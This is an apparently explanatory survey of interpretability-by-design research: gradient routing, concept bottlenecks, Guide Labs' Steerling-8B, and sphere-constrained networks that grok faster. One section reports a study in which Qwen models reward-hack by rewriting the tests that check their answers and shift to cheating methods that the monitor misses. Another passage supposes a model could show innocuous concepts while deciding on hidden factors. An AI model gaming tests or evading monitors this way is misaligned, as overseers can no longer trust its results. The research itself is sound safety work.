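The model had 254 million parameters. In each layer, one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons were reserved. At the same performance on other topics, the model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data. The method's drawback was equivalent to losing 5–6% of the training compute. Recovering the lost performance on biology took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as for a model trained with strict filtering. A model whose biology knowledge had been suppressed after training recovered with 13 million tokens.

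### Missing labels and larger models

Gradient routing's main advantage over filtering appears when labels are missing. A filter leaves unlabelled biology texts in the training data, and the model learns from them normally. Shilov and colleagues measured how much gradient routing reduces this problem by trying to remove Spanish from a bilingual model. In one test, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled and updated all the weights. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

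A reserved part of a network doesn't absorb unlabelled data if it never helps process them. DEMix, an earlier design, has a separate expert for each domain and runs only the one for the current text's domain. Cloud and colleagues labelled only some of the texts they wanted the model to forget. The general expert learned from the unlabelled ones, and deleting the reserved expert didn't remove the capability.

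Roland and colleagues tested gradient routing in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They added a small module to each MLP for each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer could then turn off the virology modules for most users and leave them on for vetted researchers. One training run, with the same compute as an ordinary one, replaced the five runs that filtering would need to produce five versions of the model. The modules added at most 10% to the active MLP parameters.

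Roland and colleagues measured what remained after deletion by finding how far into its training an ordinary model reached the same loss. With half the data unlabelled, that point for removed domains was 60% of the way through training with gradient routing and 85% with filtering. It doesn't fall to zero because general language skills also help to predict virology papers. With complete labels, gradient routing closely matched filtering at every size, but so did small adapters trained separately for each domain after the main model. The adapters worked less well in combination and when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues ran only one model at each of the two largest sizes, and did not test whether the separation survives later training, such as instruction tuning.

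*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers didn't intend. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B arithmetic puzzles in which it could cheat by rewriting the test that checked its answer. An automatic monitor detected only one of the three main ways to cheat. When the researchers penalised the cheating that the monitor caught, the model learned to cheat in another way on about 26% of attempts. They then tried leaving the reward unchanged and sending updates from the flagged attempts to a removable adapter. With both adapters in place, the model cheated on up to 38% of attempts, but without the removable one it almost never did. On a version of the puzzles that allowed no cheating, it also solved about 16 percentage points more than before training.

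This success may not depend on absorption. The model could already earn full reward through the kind of cheating the monitor caught, so training did little to push it toward other kinds, and they never became common. In some smaller experiments, undetected cheating occurred throughout training and the training method still worked. But Ward and colleagues did not see the clear separation between gradients that Shilov and colleagues reported as evidence for absorption.

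Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, the largest model in these studies, on recorded coding sessions. Half of the sessions contained cheating, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. With the adapter removed, the model cheated on none of 99 test tasks, even when the prompt told it to. A model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30% under the same prompt. Without that prompt, most methods gave similarly low rates of cheating. The researchers trained one model per method. In some of the smaller experiments, the method also reduced performance on the intended task, possibly because useful skills had formed in the part they deleted.

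### The signal that assigns a job

Modules learned their intended jobs most reliably when something besides the task loss tied particular inputs to particular parts of the network. In the artificial tasks, this was the experimenters' rule index. In gradient routing, it was labels, and an incomplete set was often enough. Document boundaries are a weaker signal. They led groups of experts to specialize in coherent subjects but did not determine which group took which subject. Load balancing and connection penalties carry no information about what each module should do.

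Even a precise label determines only where a capability should form. A virology module is an ordinary MLP inside, so an analyst who wants to know how it works still faces polysemantic neurons. The rest of the model may also have learned the capability, as with an anchored concept.

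## Concept bottlenecks, from image classifiers to language models

Gradient routing trains a capability into a chosen part of the network, but the network may still learn the same capability elsewhere. Researchers use a concept bottleneck to prevent this. Each number in this layer stands for a concept that people chose and labelled, and the network has to compute its output from the layer. The first concept bottlenecks were in image classifiers. In 2026 Guide Labs released a language model with more than 33,000 labelled concepts, although its design also lets the model bypass them.

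### Predicting through named concepts

Koh and colleagues set out the design in 2020. As Gao and colleagues describe it, a concept encoder g turns the input x into a list of concept values c, and a predictor f computes the answer y from that list alone:

c = g(x), y = f(c)

Koh and colleagues tried this on photographs of birds and X-rays of knees. For the birds, the concepts were visible attributes such as wing colour, and the answer was the species. For the knees, they were clinical signs such as bone spurs, and the answer was the severity of arthritis. Training required labels for the concepts as well as the answers.

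The two parts can learn separately or together. In independent training, the predictor learns from the true concept labels and never sees the encoder's output. In sequential training, the encoder learns first and the predictor then learns from its output. Joint training adjusts both at once to reduce

prediction loss + λ × concept loss

where a small λ lets the encoder bend the concept values towards whatever helps the prediction. The bottleneck models were about as accurate as unconstrained networks on the X-rays and somewhat less accurate on the birds.

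Concept bottlenecks also let a person correct the model while it is in use. Suppose the predictor computes severity as 0.5 + 1.5 × (bone spurs) + 1.0 × (narrowed joint). If the encoder gives an X-ray 0.1 for bone spurs and 0.9 for narrowing, the severity is 1.55. A doctor who sees a spur the encoder missed changes 0.1 to 1, and the severity rises to 2.9. Koh and colleagues found that accuracy improved considerably when they replaced wrong concept values with correct ones. The correction works only if the predictor uses the bone-spur value to represent what the doctor means by "bone spurs".

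### Leakage

A concept layer may carry information that its concepts don't name, because a value between 0 and 1 can encode more than a yes or a no. Suppose a text classifier has a concept called "sports" but none for the writer's gender, which would also help with its main task. The encoder could give sports articles by women a value of 0.95 and sports articles by men a value of 0.85. A person reading the layer would see "sports" in both cases, but a predictor with a weight of 20 on that concept would turn the difference of 0.1 into a difference of 2 in its output.

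This problem is called leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that the values concept models learn encode information beyond the named concepts, and that the obvious fixes did not fully work. Leakage is easy to miss because it can improve accuracy. It also undermines both uses of the layer, because the predictor's weight on "sports" now partly reflects gender, and someone who corrects 0.85 to 1 unknowingly overwrites a hidden signal.

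Independent training stops the predictor from learning such a code, because the predictor trains on true labels, which are exactly 0 or 1. The drawback is that the predictor isn't trained to handle the encoder's mistakes.

Leakage is most likely when the list of concepts lacks information the task needs. A strict bottleneck either discards that information or passes it through the concept values. Gao and colleagues describe hybrid models that carry it separately, so that y = f(c, z), where z is an unlabelled list of numbers. This recovers accuracy, but the predictor may then rely on z rather than the concepts. CB-LLM, a language-model version from 2025, uses adversarial training to remove information about the concepts from z. Concept embedding models instead represent each concept by a vector, which can express finer distinctions than a single number but also leaves more room for leakage.

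The shortage of concepts is much worse for language. Earlier concept sets for text covered single tasks, such as sorting news into world, sport, business and technology. Nobody had a list that covered arbitrary text, the same problem that held back neural module networks.

### Making 33,732 labels

Guide Labs, a start-up whose business depends on this approach, built such a list automatically with a system called Atlas, described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). A language model wrote free-form tags for 44 million short passages, producing about 14 million distinct tags. The researchers grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters, dropped the incoherent ones, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. They then trained a smaller model to apply the labels to the whole training corpus of about 11 billion passages.

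The final vocabulary in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* has 33,732 labels. About 33,606 describe content, 80 describe tone, 38 refer to demographic groups and 8 relate to alignment. An auditor worried about deception will therefore find few ready-made labels. The labels also describe passages of text, so a concept learned from passages about deception would indicate that the subject has come up, not that the model is deceiving someone.

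To check whether people recognise the concepts, the researchers showed annotators only the words that occur unusually often in passages with a given label. In a first round on 100 concepts, 17% of the responses rated the words as incoherent. In a second round on 34 concepts, annotators scored the Atlas name at 3.98 out of 5 for fit, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written from the same words and 2.72 or less for names borrowed from similar concepts. The names therefore suit the texts quite well, but the test did not involve the language model that Guide Labs later trained, so it can't show what that model's variables encode.

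The labels on individual passages are rougher. A language model rated the relevance of the annotator's labels to new passages at 2.94 out of 5 on average.

### One output score as a sum

Guide Labs used these labels to train Steerling-8B, which *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes as the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. It is a diffusion language model. Training hides a random share of the tokens, and the model learns to fill them in. It generates text one block of 64 tokens at a time.

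In an ordinary transformer, the final list of activations, h, goes straight to the matrix that scores the vocabulary. Steerling-8B first splits it into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is the sum of kᵢKᵢ over the labelled concepts, where Kᵢ is the learned direction for concept i and kᵢ is its activation, between 0 and 1. The second part, û, is the same kind of sum over 101,196 unlabelled concepts, which the model is free to define. The residual ε is whatever the other two parts leave over, and it is unrelated to the residual stream. For each token, the finished model uses only the 32 strongest labelled concepts and the 128 strongest unlabelled ones.

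The score of a candidate token y is the dot product of h with that token's row in the output matrix, W_y. A dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the score splits exactly:

score of y = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

Suppose the model is choosing the last word of "The judge adjourned the court". With invented numbers, and only a handful of active concepts, the score of "court" might break down like this:

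| Part | Activation | Direction · W_y | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Legal proceedings" (labelled) | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| "Tennis" (labelled) | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| "Informal tone" (labelled) | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Unlabelled concept A | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Unlabelled concept B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Residual | | | 0.6 |
| Total | | | 4.8 |

If an analyst sets "legal proceedings" to zero and holds every other term fixed, the score falls to 2.1, as the table predicts. The table alone doesn't explain why the model gives "court" a higher probability than "trial", because that depends on the difference between their scores. If "legal proceedings" also adds 2.7 to the score for "trial", it doesn't change the two words' relative probability.

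Guide Labs summarises such breakdowns with a measure called concept contribution. It is the sum of the absolute labelled and unlabelled totals, divided by that sum plus the absolute residual. Here that is (2.8 + 1.4)/(2.8 + 1.4 + 0.6) = 0.875, almost the same as Steerling-8B's average of 0.876. The figure would be the same if the labelled concepts contributed 0.4 and the unlabelled ones 3.8, so it doesn't measure how much of the output comes from concepts that someone named in advance.

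The unlabelled concepts have to be interpreted after training, a step that a bottleneck of named concepts would make unnecessary. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names each unlabelled concept from the tokens that its direction promotes most. The concepts identified this way include British spellings, the word "you" in six languages, and broken Unicode characters. On a coherence score computed from the model's representations, the unlabelled concepts centred on 0.20–0.30 and the labelled ones on 0.35–0.45, with considerable overlap. A language model rated the two groups about equally crisp based on their top tokens. Unlabelled directions aren't assigned meanings before training, so a second training run could divide up the same information differently, as happens with sparse autoencoders.

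### Four losses and a schedule

The architecture provides a slot for each concept, and the model must learn to fill the slots correctly. Training uses four loss terms, the first of which is the usual loss for predicting hidden tokens.

The second, the concept loss, compares the activations with the Atlas labels. A label applies to a whole passage and gives no hint of which tokens express the concept. The loss therefore uses the probability that the concept appears at least once:

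1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

where k₁, k₂ and so on are the concept's activations at successive tokens. If a three-token passage has activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.78. The penalty is −ln 0.78 = 0.24 if the passage has the label and −ln 0.22 = 1.53 if it does not. A passage of 150 tokens with an activation of just 0.01 at every token also comes to 0.78, so a faint activation everywhere can satisfy the loss without any particular token being responsible.

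The third term trains the unlabelled concepts to rebuild whatever the labelled ones miss, which shrinks the residual. The fourth penalises covariance between the labelled and unlabelled parts, to discourage the model from storing the same information in both. The covariance penalty detects only linear dependence. For example, if one quantity is symmetric around zero and another is its square, their covariance is zero even though the first determines the second.

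None of these terms rules out leakage, since the token-prediction loss still rewards concept activations that carry information beyond the concept itself. Guide Labs' main defence is teacher forcing, a scheduled version of Koh and colleagues' independent training. With some probability, teacher forcing replaces the model's labelled part k̂ with one calculated from the true labels. That probability starts at 1 and falls to 0.5 by the middle of the main training run.

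In an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Madsen and colleagues found that this schedule matters. They had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how well the tokens that a concept's direction promotes match the concept's name. This alignment score reached about 3.7 when teacher forcing stayed at 0.5 or above, but stalled near 2.6 when teacher forcing fell to zero. Capability did not differ, so benchmarks alone would not have revealed the change.

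In the last third of Steerling-8B's main run, the labelled and unlabelled parts began to overlap, and the independence loss rose sharply. The problem had not appeared in small experiments. The researchers attribute it to weaker teacher forcing combined with a schedule that by then hid most of the input. Changing the loss and the schedule for a final stage of 150 billion tokens, called mid-training, reduced the overlap.

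Mid-training also removed the protection against leakage, because the researchers reduced teacher forcing to zero. They did this because a user's text arrives without concept labels, so the model has to learn to work from its own predictions. Alignment stayed about the same, at 3.77 compared with 3.73 before. But alignment depends on a concept's direction, and leakage occurs in the activations. A more direct test would check whether a probe can predict some other property from the "sports" activations of passages with the same "sports" label.

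### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues set five conditions for calling a model inherently interpretable.

| Condition | Requirement | Basis in Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation take part in computing the output | The concept terms are part of each score |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of a change before anyone makes it | The score is an exact sum |
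| Validity | Training has prepared the model for the change | Training hides tokens, and later includes practice with amplified concepts |
| Interpretation | The human description fits what the variable encodes | Atlas labels, the concept loss and teacher forcing |
| Coverage | The variables account for enough of the prediction, and the explanation includes what they leave out | A small, visible residual |

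The first three concern cause and effect, and the last two concern meaning. With leakage, the first three can hold while the fourth fails. Changing the "sports" activation then has exactly the predicted effect on the output, but "sports" doesn't fully describe what changed.

The definition applies to a particular kind of explanation, and someone has to choose how much error to tolerate and how much coverage to require. The researchers say it doesn't make every neuron or attention head understandable.

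Steerling-8B also offers explanations by input and by training data. For inputs, an analyst can measure how the output changes as a token is replaced with the "hidden" marker, which the model was trained to handle. Explanations by training data are weaker. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes them as tracing an output to the data that drove it. In the technical paper, the researchers claim only that they retrieve training passages with similar representations, not that those passages caused the output.

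### How much the sum explains

The exact sum begins after the last of the transformer's 32 layers. It can attribute the answer "42" to a concept such as "arithmetic" without showing how the model added the numbers. The same is true of a refusal, a plan or a lie, because ordinary attention heads and MLPs have already done the computation behind it. An analyst who wants to know why "legal proceedings" was active has to study the transformer's layers with the usual post-hoc tools.

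An exact sum is also easy to achieve. The residual is defined as h − k̂ − û, so the three parts always add up to h, and the output matrix receives the same numbers as it would without the split. A sparse autoencoder trained on the last layer of an ordinary model would also give an exact sum if its reconstruction error were kept as a separate term. Steerling-8B differs in that labels gave many of its terms a meaning in advance, and the researchers randomly dropped the residual during training so that the model would depend on it less.

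*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier, stricter version of the design, in which only the two concept parts reach the output matrix. Madsen and colleagues later compared the two versions at 1.5 billion parameters. The model without the residual had a clearly higher loss throughout and levelled off at about 31% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a text. The model with the residual reached 36%.

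Guide Labs reports that deleting the residual from the finished Steerling-8B has only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is compatible with the earlier result, since a model may need the residual while it learns and make little use of it afterwards, at least on those tests. But the earlier result is the better measure of how much performance a true bottleneck sacrifices, and the loss was large enough for the company to keep the residual.

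### The objection to training on labels

A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises a different worry. The writer sees the model as essentially a diffusion model with a sparse autoencoder before the output, plus a loss that pushes the autoencoder's activations towards human labels. Training on an interpretability signal is risky, and the writer suspects it could make the model look interpretable even though the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

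Steerling-8B's architecture addresses part of this problem. A probe trained alongside a model could learn to detect "legal proceedings" even if the model made no use of it. In Steerling-8B, the concept's activation multiplies a direction that enters the score, so changing the activation while holding the other terms fixed changes the score by a known amount.

Splitting the output scores into contributions from concepts doesn't explain how the model reached its decision. The layers below could compute an answer from factors that no label describes, then activate innocuous concepts whose directions add up to that answer. The losses would not penalise this, because the concept loss depends only on whether the activations match the passage's labels, and the token loss depends only on the output. The unlabelled concepts and the residual could supply any part of the answer that the innocuous concepts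 didn't. There is no evidence that Steerling-8B does this, but its output scores would still split into an exact sum if it did.

### Steering through the concepts

If the concepts drive the output, amplifying one should make the model write about it. Guide Labs amplifies a concept by adding its direction to the activations at a chosen layer and every layer above it. The change therefore passes through transformer layers before it reaches the bottleneck, so the exact sum isn't enough to predict its full effect.

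Madsen and colleagues tested steering on 72 random concepts. They scored the texts from 0 to 2, as in *AxBench*, but only for the presence of the concept and for quality.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| After main training, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After main training, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After main training, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
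| After mid-training, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After the main run, steering made the text noticeably worse, and roughly a third of the concepts never became active at any strength, a problem the researchers associate with rarer concepts. They concluded that the model had not learned to respond to amplified concepts because its training had not included any. During mid-training, they added four short phases in which they amplified concepts and trained the model to activate them and favour their characteristic words. Steering then worked almost as well as prompting had on the earlier model. To give users a working control, the researchers had to build a named direction into the architecture and separately train the model to respond to it.

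*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable outside test. The researchers gave Steerling-8B 400 short patient cases, and it flagged 51 of the 144 that were hazardous. They then changed the activations of the 20 labelled concepts most closely associated with each kind of hazard. On a set of cases where the model had missed 85 hazards and caught 47, the best of their main settings corrected 17 misses but made the model miss 25 hazards it had caught. That setting switched the hazard concepts off, which would not be expected to improve detection. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 misses and lost 29 correct detections, and the difference between the two results was not statistically significant.

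Basu and colleagues conclude that the concepts contribute very little, noting that 99.92% of the activations were below 0.01. But the remaining 0.08% of 33,732 concepts is about 27, roughly the number expected from a model that uses 32 labelled concepts per token. They also call the library medical, although only 8% of its concepts fall under medicine.

The intervention more likely failed because the model had little relevant knowledge to bring out. It flagged 35% of the hazardous cases and 30% of the harmless ones, so it could barely tell them apart. The weights Guide Labs had released in February 2026 were for a base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The experiment is good evidence that editing concepts does not rescue a weak model, but it does little to establish whether the concepts affect a competent one. For comparison, Basu and colleagues steered Qwen 2.5 7B,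 an ordinary model, along a direction found after training. At high strength, this corrected 19 of 79 misses and made the model miss 4 of the 65 hazardous cases it had previously caught, but Qwen was already better at the task before steering.

### The cost in capability

The concept module makes up about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. Its share was 89% in a test model with a 10-million-parameter transformer, and Madsen and colleagues expect it to fall below 1% in the largest models. That holds if the concept library stays the same size, but the company hopes to expand it to millions of concepts. In Steerling-8B, each labelled concept needs two lists of 4,096 numbers, one to detect it and one for its direction, so the current labelled concepts need about 276 million numbers in total. A million labelled concepts would need about 8 billion, as many as the whole model has now, unless the researchers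 compressed them as they did the unlabelled directions.

To find out whether the constraint makes models weaker, they trained diffusion models and ordinary next-token models, with and without concepts, at four levels of compute each. They then fitted curves to the lowest loss at each level. Another fit estimated the floor that the loss would approach with unlimited parameters and data:

loss = floor + A / (parameters)^α + B / (training tokens)^β

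| Model | Fall in loss per tenfold compute | Fitted floor | 90% interval for the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 13% | 1.857 | 1.52 to 1.93 |
| Next-token with concepts | 15% | 1.193 | 0.49 to 1.59 |
| Diffusion | 11% | 2.658 | 1.95 to 2.84 |
| Diffusion with concepts | 15% | 1.942 | 0.14 to 2.47 |

Madsen and colleagues interpret these results as a small, fixed offset. With a fixed offset, the two curves in each pair would fall at the same rate, but the models with concepts improve faster and have a lower floor. Taken literally, the fits imply that adding concepts eventually makes a model better. The researchers more plausibly attribute the faster improvement to the smallest models, in which the library is larger than the rest of the network. This makes their losses start too high and then fall quickly. If so, the fitted floors are distorted too, and the fits can't be used to estimate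 the long-run gap. The intervals within each pair also overlap.

The comparison also covers a limited range of compute. The researchers describe it as three orders of magnitude, but the models without concepts run only from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, and those with concepts from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²², which is 760 times the most used for any model without concepts. The fit predicted its loss fairly well, at 2.61 compared with an actual 2.72. This supports the claim that models with concepts improve predictably, but it doesn't show how much lower the loss would have been without concepts. The best evidence that concepts reduce performance only slightly is still at small scale, where Ismail and colleagues found that benchmark curves with and without the concept module almost overlapped for three sizes of model.

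The interpretability measures also improved with compute, although compute alone explained only half to three-quarters of their variation. Detection of labelled concepts improved mainly with more parameters, and alignment mainly with more training text. For Steerling-8B, the fit predicted a concept contribution of 0.915, but the actual value was 0.876. The residual's share was therefore 12.4%, almost half as large again as the predicted 8.5%.

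Guide Labs also compared Steerling-8B, which it trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, with six open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of their average. The last column below leaves out GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Average of seven benchmarks | GSM8K | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.9 |
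| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 13.1 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 17.4 | 54.6 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 48.7 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 46.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 70.3 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

Steerling-8B beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek only because of GSM8K, where its score rose from 14.0 to 44.4 during mid-training on a mixture with much more mathematics. It is slightly behind both on the other six benchmarks. The comparison therefore reflects the choice of training data as much as the architecture. Most of these rival models date from 2023 and 2024.

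A model with the same 8 billion parameters, data and schedule but no concepts would separate the two. Guide Labs does not report one. The main run took about 161,000 GPU-hours, and a proper control would have needed nearly as many again.

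## Fixing the geometry of representations before and during training

Guide Labs chose the names of Steerling-8B's concepts, but training determined the direction for each one. Researchers can also constrain the geometry itself. A hard constraint, set before training, can force every representation to have the same length. A soft constraint adds terms to the training objective that pull examples of a concept towards a chosen direction. Researchers have tried fixed lengths on small arithmetic problems and on language models with up to 30 billion parameters. The main work on chosen directions, a method called Sparse Concept Anchoring, has so far used only small networks that encode colours.

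### The clock inside a trained network

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. In the usual experiment, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and a total of 113 counts as 0. That gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. The experimenters train a small transformer on 30% of these pairs and test it on the rest.

Networks trained this way often show delayed generalisation, known as grokking. They soon get every training sum right but do little better than chance on held-out sums, sometimes for tens of thousands more passes through the data. Then accuracy on the held-out sums rises to nearly 100%.

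Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, builds on a discovery that Neel Nanda and colleagues made in 2023 by taking such a network apart after training. The network had placed each number x on a circle:

x → (cos(2πkx/113), sin(2πkx/113))

The whole number k, the frequency, is how many times the points go round the circle as x runs from 0 to 112. The network then adds two numbers by adding their angles, using identities such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. A candidate answer c receives a score of

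cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which equals 1 when c is correct. With k = 1, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998, so one slow frequency barely separates right from wrong. Networks therefore combine several. With frequencies of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, the correct answer has a total score of 5, and an answer that is off by one has a total of about −2.

These are called Fourier features, after the mathematics that describes a pattern as a sum of waves. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found them again in all three of its models after grokking.

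### Keeping every vector at length one

The circular solution uses only angles, but an ordinary transformer can also store information in the length of its vectors. Lengthening the vectors is also an easy way to reduce the training loss. If a network gives two answers scores of 2 and 1, the first gets a probability of 73%. Doubling both scores raises that to 88% without changing which answer scores higher. Yildirim suspected that the freedom to vary length prolongs memorisation, and removed it before training.

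The method divides each vector in the residual stream by its own length:

Π(x) = x / ‖x‖

h ← Π(h + attention(h)), then h ← Π(h + MLP(h))

Every representation then lies on a sphere of radius 1. The output layer has a matching limit. It compares the final vector h with a vector w_c for each answer:

score of c = τ × cos(angle between h and w_c)

Yildirim set τ to 10, so no score can exceed 10 or fall below −10.

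The table gives the average epoch, over ten random seeds, at which networks began to generalise on modular addition. Each epoch is one update on all the training sums. LayerNorm and RMSNorm are the usual methods of rescaling activations in a transformer. The baselines used weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

| Network | Learning rate 0.0001 | Learning rate 0.0006 |
|---|---|---|
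| LayerNorm | 54,160 | 7,800 |
| RMSNorm | 51,240 | 7,300 |
| Sphere with weight decay | 2,400 | 1,560 |
| Sphere without weight decay | 2,480 | 820 |
| Sphere without weight decay, starting from Fourier features | 2,100 | 711 |

The sphere without weight decay was 22 times as fast as LayerNorm at the lower learning rate and 9.5 times as fast at the higher rate. Raising the learning rate alone made the LayerNorm network seven times as fast, so the advantage depends a good deal on how well the baseline is tuned. On modular multiplication, the sphere reached 95% test accuracy after 2,200 epochs, compared with 28,220 for LayerNorm.

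Yildirim then analysed the trained networks to see whether they had learned the circular solution. When only the five strongest frequencies could influence the output, the sphere network still got 99.96% of the sums right. A single frequency explained up to about 54% of the variance in the ordinary network's MLP activations and up to about 63% in the sphere network's, but no more than 29% in a sphere network trained with weight decay. The constraint therefore made the expected structure likely but didn't guarantee that it would form cleanly, and only analysis after training could show how cleanly it had.

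In a separate change that did not use a sphere, Yildirim fixed the attention weights so that each of the three tokens in a sum always received a third of the attention. The network therefore gives the same output for a + b and b + a. With this change, the LayerNorm network reached 100% test accuracy in all ten runs, and training and test accuracy rose together.

### A task without a circle

Yildirim tested whether the sphere helps with any task or only with suitable ones by training the same networks to combine the 120 permutations (rearrangements) of five objects. The order of the permutations affects the result. For example, starting with the cards ABCDE, swapping the first two and then moving the first card to the end gives ACDEB, while the opposite order gives CBDEA. Angles on a circle add up to the same total in either order, so the clock method can't solve this task. Earlier analyses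 of networks that had learned the task found structures with more dimensions.

The LayerNorm baseline failed to generalise in 2 of 10 runs and took 39,900 epochs on average in the other eight. The model constrained to a sphere failed to generalise in 10 of 10 runs, with or without weight decay, even though it learned every training example. Yildirim concludes that the constraint helps only when it matches the symmetry of the task.

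The control shows that the sphere doesn't speed up learning on every task, but it is weaker evidence for the explanation. No network had learned the permutations within 100,000 epochs at the earlier learning rates, so Yildirim used 0.001 for all of them. The published addition results only go up to a learning rate of 0.0006, where the sphere with weight decay was already less consistent from seed to seed than at 0.0001. Networks with the sphere may train poorly when updates are large and the task is hard. Training them on addition at 0.001 would help to test this.

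The sphere also has enough room for a solution. One can write a permutation of five objects as a 5 × 5 grid with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Read as a list of 25 numbers, every such grid has length √5, so dividing by √5 puts all 120 permutations at distinct points on the unit sphere. This takes 25 dimensions, and the networks had 128. Yildirim claims only that networks failed to find a solution under these conditions, not that the sphere rules one out.

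### Sixteen combinations of the same ingredients

Yildirim's sphere networks differed from the baselines in several ways at once. To separate the effects of these differences, Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, trained networks with every combination of four choices: whether to project the residual stream onto the sphere, whether to give the output vectors w_c a length of 1, whether to multiply the scores by 10, and whether to use weight decay. They ran each of the 16 combinations with ten seeds, for up to 50,000 epochs. None of the networks started from Fourier features.

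The table shows the average epoch at which test accuracy first passed 95% in the networks with weight decay. All ten runs succeeded except where noted.

| Output vectors | Score multiplier | No sphere | Sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any length | 1 | 44,100 (2 of 10 runs) | 4,500 |
| Any length | 10 | 21,900 | 2,760 |
| Length 1 | 1 | 24,680 | 660 |
| Length 1 | 10 | 9,420 | 820 |

Networks with the sphere generalised 8 to 37 times as fast, but most of the networks without it also generalised, so it was not necessary. It was not sufficient either, because without weight decay it worked only in combination with output vectors of length 1. The ratios also overstate the sphere's benefit, because these baselines had no normalisation at all. At the same learning rate, Yildirim's LayerNorm baseline needed only 7,800 epochs.

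Surprisingly, the networks in the third row generalised fastest, even though a multiplier of 1 prevents them from giving any answer a high probability. Even if the correct answer had a cosine of 1 and all 112 wrong answers had a cosine of −1, the correct answer's probability would be only 6%. The networks can still be accurate because accuracy requires only that the correct answer has the highest score.

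This fits the idea that limits on size matter more than the match between a sphere and a circle. Projection affects both the match and the size of the numbers that enter the output layer, and Hampton and colleagues say their comparisons can't separate the two effects. Other work also points to size. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) found that the overall size of the weights controls how long grokking is delayed in networks without normalisation. *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization* (2026) used a penalty on length to make networks, including a small language-model architecture with 10 million parameters, grok up to six times as fast.

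Hampton and colleagues also found failures that a mismatch of symmetry wouldn't predict. The full design, with the sphere and a Fourier start, generalised in only 1 of 10 runs on subtraction and in none on addition with a modulus of 59, even though a circle can represent both tasks. These failures may have other explanations, since a modulus of 59 leaves only about 1,044 training sums and the starting frequencies were chosen for a modulus of 113. The researchers also ran no baseline on either task. But the results make the permutation failure harder to interpret, because the sphere can evidently fail even when its geometry suits the problem.

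The method's failure in deeper networks is a more serious concern for scaling it up. The full design succeeded in all ten runs with one layer and in nine of ten with two, but in none with 10, 11, 12 or 16 layers, while the baseline continued to generalise. Even with two layers, early success did not always last. In a separate set of 25 runs, the sphere networks passed 95% after 1,608 epochs on average and the baselines after 18,368. At epoch 50,000, 20 of the sphere networks and 23 of the baselines were still above that level.

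Yildirim could choose a suitable constraint because Nanda and colleagues had already found the circle. Nobody has a comparable account of how a network should represent ordinary text, and Yildirim doubts that any single geometry would speed up learning across the many kinds of structure in text.

### Language models on a sphere

Spheres have nevertheless made language models learn faster. Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *nGPT*, designed a "normalized Transformer" at the chip company NVIDIA. It keeps the residual stream at length 1 and also rescales the vectors that make up the embeddings and weight matrices after every training step. Each layer moves the stream part of the way towards its own suggestion:

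h ← Norm(h + α(h_A − h))

Here h_A is the output of the attention block, rescaled to length 1, and α is a learned step size for each coordinate. If α is 0.2, the stream moves a fifth of the way to h_A before the final rescaling. The MLP has a similar step. Analysts can therefore use α as a direct measure of how strongly each block changes the stream. In the trained models, it averaged 0.20–0.25 for attention and 0.32–0.37 for the MLPs.

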